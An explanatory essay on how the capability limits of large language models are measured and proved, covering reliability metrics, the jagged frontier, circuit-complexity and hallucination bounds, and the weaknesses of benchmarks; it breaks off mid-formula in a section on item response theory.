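# How the limits of large language models are found, and how well they may be known by 2035

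## What it means to know a model's limits

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. An agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a code runner, so it can act over many steps. For example, it might open a file, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try again.

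In 2026, large language models solve research-level problems in mathematics but still fail some tasks that most people find easy. Anyone who relies on a model for work such as answering tax questions or writing code needs to know where it will fail, and its best achievements are a poor guide to that.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) identifies an LLM with a single mathematical function. The function takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually with some randomness. That token is added to the list and the function runs again. The prompt, the rule for picking tokens, the content filters and the tools are all outside the function, and Harding and Sharadin treat them as background conditions.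 Customers use "the model" to mean the function and all these other parts together, and the company that sells it can change any of them.

### What a claim about a boundary has to state

A capability boundary is the line between the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, under stated conditions, and the tasks it does not. Describing that line requires specifying the task, the success rate, the conditions (prompt, tools, time) and the model version. For example, somebody could check the claim that "the March version of this model, with a spreadsheet tool and ten minutes per invoice, enters the right total 95 times in 100" because it includes all four, whereas "AI can do bookkeeping" includes none of them.

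A model can give a right answer without using the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but not by adding the numbers. The same problem arises in practice when a model has memorised the answers to a test.

One success proves little about a model's ability, because a program that picks every token at random will also produce any correct answer given enough tries. One failure proves little too. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists several reasons why a capable model may miss a single item, including ambiguous wording and a fault in the software that reads the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, a chance of success that is practically zero and a chosen rate that counts as reliable.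 The model sometimes succeeds on tasks between these thresholds, and two people who disagree about what it "can do" may simply have chosen different success rates as their cutoff.

Where to draw a model's limit depends on how the model is used. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. If the ability is harmful, even one success may be too many.

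Test conditions affect a model's performance, often greatly. Worked examples in the prompt raise scores on many tasks, and so does an instruction to reason step by step. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time or further training. It rests on cognitive scientists' distinction between competence and performance. Someone who can tell an antique vase from a forgery may fail to do so in bad light, without having lost the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or some steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require more training.

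A model that cannot do a task looks the same as one that can but has been prompted badly, until someone finds the right prompt. According to Harding and Sharadin, most practitioners take a model to be able to do a task if there are any conditions under which it does the task reliably. They think this standard is too generous because it counts coincidental successes. By this standard, "the model cannot do this" is a claim about every possible prompt and tool, which no finite series of tests can establish.

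A claim about a model's limits should name the version, because companies replace their models. Claims about agents need more detail. The minimal record in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) includes the task, trial, versions and budget, along with the model, prompts, tools and memory. Harding and Sharadin would go further and count a model with a complex enough system around it as a new model. Either way, a measured limit describes only the combination of model and components that was tested.

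### Ceiling and floor

A model's ceiling is the hardest tasks it can complete at least sometimes, and its floor is the tasks it completes every time. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, corresponds to the ceiling, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed, corresponds to the floor. Pass@k suits work where answers are easy to check, such as code with automatic tests, since a user can generate many answers and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits work where every attempt matters. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which handle refunds and flight changes for many different customers.

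The best models answer the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) correctly on about 98% of single attempts. If a model succeeds at that rate and its attempts are independent, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.02^4, or about one in six million, so pass@4, the ceiling measure, is almost 100%. The chance that all four succeed, pass^4, is 0.98^4, or about 92%, so a user who needs four correct results in a row has about a one-in-thirteen chance of at least one error. In general, for independent attempts with success rate p, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

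Testers do not know p, so they run a task n times, count the successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs would have passed. With 6 successes in 8 runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%. At least one success appears in 27 of the 28 pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 96%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) adopted this method for pass@k because putting the observed success rate into the formula gives estimates that are consistently too low.

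Real attempts are not fully independent, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. An average of 98% could mean that the model has a 98% chance on every task, or that it always completes 98 tasks in a hundred and never completes the other two. In the second case, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 98%, and extra attempts don't help. Actual results fall in between. On the auditing tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69% on one try, 44% on all eight tries and 87% on at least one of eight. If the attempts had been independent, with a 69% chance of success on every task, the last two figures would have been about 5% and almost 100%.

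*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for this dependence. If each task has its own hidden success rate, the correlation between attempts at the same task is the variance of those rates divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average rate. Opus 5.5 had an average rate of 69% and passed both of two attempts 60% of the time, so its correlation is (0.60 − 0.69²) / (0.69 × 0.31), or about 0.58. A rule of thumb in *UpSkill* (2026) estimates the equivalent number of independent attempts by dividing the actual number, k, by 1 + (k − 1) times the correlation. Eight attempts are then equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. This crude rule predicts a pass@8 of roughly 84%, close to the 87% in the results.

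The test itself can make attempts more dependent on each other. If an agent alters a database on its first attempt, its second attempt starts with the altered database unless the testers reset everything in between. According to *Bank-World* (2026), pass^k can be read as a forecast for fresh attempts only if the settings also stay fixed. Testers who ignore these problems will be overconfident in their results. According to *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), error margins that treat each attempt as a separate piece of evidence are typically about 1.5 times narrower than margins that treat each task that way.

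Knowing a model's limits depends as much on how its failures are spread across tasks as on how many there are. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 have almost the same single-try score on the same auditing tasks, 28% and 29%, but Gemini passed 18% of the tasks on all eight tries and Kimi passed practically none. Most of Gemini's successes therefore come from tasks it passes every time, and a user could learn which ones those are. Kimi's successes are more scattered. After Kimi passes a task once, a second try succeeds about 59% of the time, compared with 79% for Gemini.

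Rabanser and colleagues tested this kind of consistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models). Where they could, they turned off the randomness in picking tokens. Outcomes still varied from run to run, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, much less than accuracy did. The two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and reliability did improve moderately on one of them, so it is unclear how far reliability lags behind accuracy on other tasks.

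### The jagged frontier

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones, so someone who teaches calculus can be trusted to count the letters in a word. Language models can do some very hard tasks but fail at some easy ones. This uneven boundary is called the jagged frontier, a name that goes back to a 2023 experiment with consultants. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) calls much the same pattern "ability inversion" and gives counting and simple manipulation of symbols as examples of the weak spots. The paper also notes that a score rarely explains why a model failed. A model that fails a reasoning test may have reasoned badly, or it may have lost track of something earlier in the text.

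"Easy" here means easy for people. A program that predicts text need not share the human order of difficulty, and the frontier might look smooth if tasks were ordered differently. Nobody knows that ordering, so users rely on their own, which misleads them. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that the model can do a similar task that seems simpler, so testers have to test both.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research on these failures and sorts them into three types. Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and turn up across many tasks. GPT-4, for example, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a failure known as the "reversal curse". Application-specific failures belong to one domain in which people expect competence. GPT-4 struggled, for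 instance, with tests that children find trivial, which ask what another person believes, such as what someone would expect to find inside a closed container with the wrong label. Robustness failures appear when someone changes a question in a way that should make no difference. One model worked out a woman's age correctly but got it wrong after researchers added an irrelevant sentence about somebody's father.

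Most of these examples come from older models, so they illustrate the types but are poor evidence about current products. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard belief tests that GPT-3 largely failed, although small changes to the tests still cause errors. The types also overlap. A failure built into one architecture need not occur in others. According to the survey, the reversal curse does not affect BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions.

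### Two senses of knowing the limits

Whether people will know by 2035 what large language models can and cannot do depends on what "knowing the limits" means. Expert essays from 2025 about life in 2035 touch on this question.

Knowing a model's limits can mean knowing what one version can and can't do, under stated conditions, on tasks that somebody cares about. This is ordinary measurement, and how well people can do it depends mostly on how much they are willing to spend. It is expensive because a model's abilities are uneven across tasks (the "jagged frontier"), so testers have to check many tasks separately, and because the results start to go out of date when the next version comes out.

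It can also mean knowing the limits of every language model that anyone could build. One model that does a task reliably shows that language models can do it, but however many models fail, a later one with a different size, training or tools might succeed. Only an argument that covers every model of a certain kind can establish such a limit, and it applies only as far as its assumptions fit the systems people actually use.

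Progress in finding the limits of particular models does not guarantee progress in finding the limits of the technology as a whole, or vice versa. Users in 2035 might know in detail what that year's models can and cannot do, but have little idea what the following year's will do. Or theorists might have firm results about the technology that are too general to help a nurse decide whether to trust a particular answer.

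The evidence on both comes from several kinds of work:

- Mathematicians and computer scientists prove what models of a given design cannot compute. This is the only kind that bears directly on the technology as a whole.
- Benchmarks compare many models on the same tasks, cheaply and repeatably.
- Controlled experiments change one thing, such as the wording of a question or the time allowed, and measure what happens to the success rate.
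- Tests with long tasks and real work look for the point at which an agent stops finishing the job.
- Studies of users measure how people perform with a model's help, and whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail.
- After release, investigators collect incidents, meaning recorded cases in which a system in use caused or nearly caused harm.

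## Limits that can be proved

A proof of a limit on language models starts from a definition of a model and shows that no system fitting that definition can do a particular task. Usually, a model counts as solving a problem only if it answers every possible input correctly, however long the input is. A model could fail this standard and still correctly answer every question anyone ever asks it. Some proofs also rest on conjectures that most mathematicians believe but nobody has proved.

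### Answering at once and writing out the steps

Almost all LLMs are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, and all positions do this at the same time. A longer text therefore requires more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

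Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and a prompt says to swap the first and second cups, then the second and fifth, then the first and third. The order becomes BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA. Tracking the cups requires remembering only the current order, one of 120, and updating it after each swap. Computer scientists use the term finite automaton for a process like this, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. Following 1,000 swaps this way takes 1,000 steps in a row, and a typical transformer has fewer layers than that.

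A program can merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, handling all 500 pairs in a chain of 1,000 swaps at once. Merging the results in pairs leaves 250, and after ten rounds one rearrangement stands for the whole chain. A million swaps take 20 rounds. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly with the length of the chain, while the model's number of layers stays fixed.

Complexity theory makes this precise with circuits, which *LED* (2026) defines. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input's length, including gates that output the majority of their inputs. Checking whether most votes in a list are "yes" is in TC⁰. NC¹ contains TC⁰ and allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as merging swaps requires. Following swaps of five cups is in NC¹, and a theorem that David Barrington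 proved in the 1980s shows that it is one of the hardest problems in that class.

A transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can follow the cups through chains of every length. Most theorists think it is smaller, but proving it would settle a major open problem, according to *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026). *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Hahn, which relies on no conjecture, that transformers with a simplified "hard" form of attention cannot tell whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. The proof extends to the softer attention in real models only under further assumptions.

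The limit is higher when a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass through the layers. The model can write BACDE after the first swap, read that back along with the second swap, write BECDA, and continue. The text serves as memory, and each pass has to make only one update. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much these steps add for an input of length n.

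| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether most votes are "yes" |
| About log n | At most slightly more | None known |
| About n | Adds every finite automaton | Following the cups |
| About n² | Adds some problems on networks | Whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

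In general, a transformer that writes t steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. An ordinary computer can reproduce whatever the transformer does in roughly t² + n² steps, so writing steps doesn't let a transformer compute anything that a computer can't. A later paper, *LED*, tightens the second row. It reports that log n steps leave a transformer inside TC⁰, under slightly different assumptions about precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no bound on the number of steps, transformers can imitate any Turing machine, so their design doesn't rule out anything that a computer can do.

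The positive results show what a model could do with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal construct such weights by hand, for an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered design. Training is not guaranteed to find them. Researchers still dispute how reliably reasoning models carry out long written procedures, such as those for solving puzzles.

The negative result is also weaker in practice than it sounds. If each round of merging takes five layers, a transformer with 100 layers would have enough to handle a million swaps without writing anything down. The theorem therefore doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail.

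Experiments fit the theory loosely. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that in 2021 researchers trained a model with 6 billion parameters to answer school mathematics problems without intermediate steps, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. School problems are short, so a theorem about ever longer inputs cannot explain that drop by itself. The paper's own tests found no benefit from written steps on tasks inside TC⁰. This is consistent with the theory, but it would also be expected if the tasks were already easy for the models.

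### How often a base model must be wrong

Giving somebody's birthday takes almost no computation, yet models often get birthdays wrong. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues used statistics to derive a lower bound on the rate of such errors. The bound applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where they learn to predict text.

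Their idea is to use the model as a judge of statements. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, and as an error otherwise. The test for this judge is an equal mix of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training data, and errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate as a judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

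where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and the cutoff is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the source.

The proof, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give in full, deals separately with the judge's two possible mistakes:

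- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the judge accepts it, the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- **Rejecting a valid statement.** Valid statements appear in the test at half their natural frequency, so doubling this error rate gives the natural frequency of the rejected ones. A calibrated model produces statements below the cutoff about that often. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false.

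For example, suppose a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is 1%. In the version of the theorem that includes questions, each birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The model's answers must then be false at least roughly 18% of the time (20% − 0.5% − 1%).

A model misjudges birthdays because no pattern connects names to dates, so learning some people's birthdays does not help with anyone else's. Its errors therefore depend on how many birthdays the training data left out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that occur exactly once. If 20 of 100 mentions of birthdays are of people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will be of people not yet mentioned. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once,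 but the method uses them only to estimate how many it never saw.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full theorem subtracts corrections that shrink as the number of training examples, N, grows. With s for the share of facts seen once, the bound for birthdays is

rate of false output ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

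and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For a perfectly calibrated model and s = 20%, a hundred million examples guarantee an error rate of about 18%, but a million guarantee only about 8%. The bound leaves little room for improvement, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about s once N is large.

Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as expected for facts repeated many times in training data. Yet they invent references to books and articles, even though most publications also appear there repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor fit between the model and the task. Counting letters is another example of poor fit, because models read tokens, which usually span several letters. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons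 in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted one.

### Answering "I don't know"

The bound does not apply to a model that has lost its calibration, which later training can cause. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, so they call hallucinations inevitable only for base models.

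"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that common scoring rules discourage models from answering "I don't know". If only right answers earn points, a guess by a model that is 30% sure has an expected score of 0.3 points, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess has a positive expected score only when the model is more than t sure. At t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess by a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points.

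Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on 4,326 factual questions, using four models released in 2025 and a simple safeguard: each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models. If the rule set no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

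Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent a model from producing false statements, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which true statements are a small fraction of all possible ones and every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. If at most a million of a billion missing statements are true, each has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. So if a model can produce any statement from outside its training data, there is at least a 99.9% chance that it can produce a false one. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and more training data alone does not prevent it.

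The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava tested their idea on very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. In these models, the rate of new statements closely tracked the rate of false ones. They leave open whether the same is true of modern LLMs, and they note that feedback on a model's answers might reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new statements.

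### Is every model bound to hallucinate?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the broader claim that every LLM a computer can run will hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompt. They use Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They list all the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If each correct answer instead differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

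It is hard to draw conclusions about the real world from this imaginary one. Its answers are correct only by definition, and Xu and colleagues chose them to contradict the models. They need not correspond to anything that people ask. The same construction produces errors in any program that always gives an answer, including software that people have relied on for decades. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover models that draw on databases or other tools, and that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering. Their argument also does not explain errors on problems that a model has the computing power to solve, which include most factual questions.

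Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability of being asked. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 words fails on infinitely many questions, but users would ask one only about once in a million questions. Confirming so low a rate would take a great many tests. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, some training method can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily low.

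The reply's proof is no more practical than the one it answers, because it relies on memorising the answer to every short question, and an alphabet of 27 characters allows more than 10^28 strings of 20 characters. The reply still succeeds against the claim it addresses. If a real model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or training, and a diagonal argument cannot show how often the model will hallucinate or on which questions.

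Even a program that may abstain has provable limits. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" but must always stop. In any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no such program can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every statement the theory refutes, even if it abstains on all others. To avoid errors, it must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes. The result depends on the subject, since a program can settle every question in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura notes that such worst-case theorems do not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

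### Limits that remain with tools

The assumptions of these proofs don't hold for many products in 2026. An agent with a code runner can follow the cups by writing a short program, and a model with a search engine can look up a birthday that was missing from its training data. Neither tool makes a model reliable. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the scoring rewards guesses, a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons, but still hallucinates.

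Some limits hold no matter what tools a model has. Listing every string of 100 zeros and ones takes more than 10^30 lines, and a model can only guess a birthday that nobody recorded. These limits apply equally to people and ordinary software, so they do not show how language models differ from either.

The proofs are most useful for deciding what to test in a particular product: long chains of dependent steps when the model has little room to write, and facts that few sources record. Only measurement can show how often a given model fails on either.

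## Benchmark scores

Most published measurements of language models are benchmark scores, usually the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Benchmarks have long influenced the direction of AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) partly attributes a long decline in interest and funding to a 1987 speech benchmark, on which AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. Interest and funding began to recover in 2012, when a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories.

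### How a benchmark is made

The makers of a benchmark choose an ability, find tasks that require it and decide how to score the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and uses one, GSM8K, as an example. GSM8K is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning with school word problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. Its makers gave the question writers varied starting points and had people check the problems before release.

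The questions are a sample of all those that could test the ability, so how the makers pick them matters. Ideally, the makers define the full range of tasks, then either draw from it at random or deliberately include tasks from each part. Only 17% of the benchmarks in the review used any random sampling. About 43% included new handwritten questions, almost as many reused questions from older benchmarks, and 31% included questions generated by a language model.

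Scoring can go wrong even when the stored answers are right. At least 81% of the benchmarks score some answers by exact match, which is easy to run but strict. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts about Arab culture. The stored answers were in Arabic, so the scoring program rejected many correct answers in English. Adding other names for the same answers raised the number of facts that a model seemed to know in English from 6 to 30 out of 200.

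A score also has a margin of error, because another set of questions chosen in the same way would give a slightly different result. With n independent questions and a share p of right answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). If a model gets 450 of 500 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.34 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.6 points, so the model would probably score between 87.4% and 92.6% on a very large set of similar questions. If two such models each answer a different set of 500 questions, a gap of less than about 3.7 points could easily be luck. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

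This margin covers only the chance involved in which questions were chosen. Leaked questions, mistakes in the answer key and a poor choice of task cause errors that do not shrink as the benchmark grows.

### How fast the ceilings have moved

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

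Two earlier OpenAI models had intermediate scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the original 48 problems in each of two runs, and 8 different problems across both. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. A score of 38% on 48 problems has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but the rise from 5% to 97.6% is far larger.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, and does not treat the gap as statistically significant. This is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but later models need to be checked separately.

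Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, rose almost as far. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 using tools, which may account for part of the gain. The test's makers have since issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original among its "legacy" tests, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

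Test makers usually respond to high scores by making harder tests. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model has a budget of $300 and must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the four other systems solved none.

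By then AI had solved several well-known open problems, but mostly outside controlled tests. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of failed attempts, nobody can work out a success rate. Testing on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget gives a success rate, but only for that budget.

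### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. With R for the result,

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is two standard errors, the index is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues found an index of at least 0.7, which they call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

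These counts depend heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 91%. With the square root, the index is about 0.76 and the benchmark counts as saturated. With the actual number of questions, the index is about 0.002. When the researchers used the actual numbers throughout, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though their order changed little. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated ones.

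The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so five models that tie at 30% get a value of 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a better model could still pull ahead. They add that saturation can be good news, because models that score near the maximum on a valid test can do the task.

Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

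Many test makers keep their questions secret so that models can't learn them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They suggest that developers can tune their models to a familiar type of question without seeing the test. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Some, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, still separated the models after years of use. Experts may write questions with more depth and fewer shortcuts. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the study could not fully separate the effects of age and curation.

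### Why a high score can mislead

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It happens even when developers act in good faith, because they train on web text and benchmarks end up on the web. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, which suggests they had seen some of the originals. More recently, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical software flaws. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

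Memorising an answer is the extreme case. A model may instead combine published results in a new way, as much human research does. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that it can be hard to judge where a solution lies between the two, and using open problems doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because part of a solution may already be published.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key usually lower scores. If 5% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the key. Programming tests can also mark correct answers wrong when their automatic checks are too narrow. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, had checks that rejected working solutions. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 40 had a documented quality problem, such as contamination, ambiguous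 questions or wrong answers.

Even a clean test can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. AIME, an American mathematics exam, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to calculate with. Bean and colleagues observe that a good AIME score would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

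In the review, 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53% came with evidence of their validity. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. An earlier critique, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022), argues that no finite set of questions can measure "general" ability, because every benchmark is specific to the data and setting its makers chose. If that is right, better sampling of questions helps only after someone has named a narrower ability to test.

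### The case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, written for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers tune their models to the test, and the results often fail to carry over to real use. Yet competition on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances. Hardt explains this by saying that the ranking of models carries over from one test to another even though their scores do not.

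The evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the important model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt is less confident about language models. Each company chooses its own training data, so a worse model can win because its data prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Adding a weak model to a ranking that combines many tasks can change the order of the best models, a flaw also found in voting systems. Grading is also getting harder as models overtake the people who check their answers. Testers can use another model as the judge and correct its biases with a small number of human-checked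 answers. But if the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

Rankings help a buyer choose between two models, but both may fail at the buyer's task. Finding where a model fails requires methods that use the answers to individual questions.

### Placing models and questions on one scale

Item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

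P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

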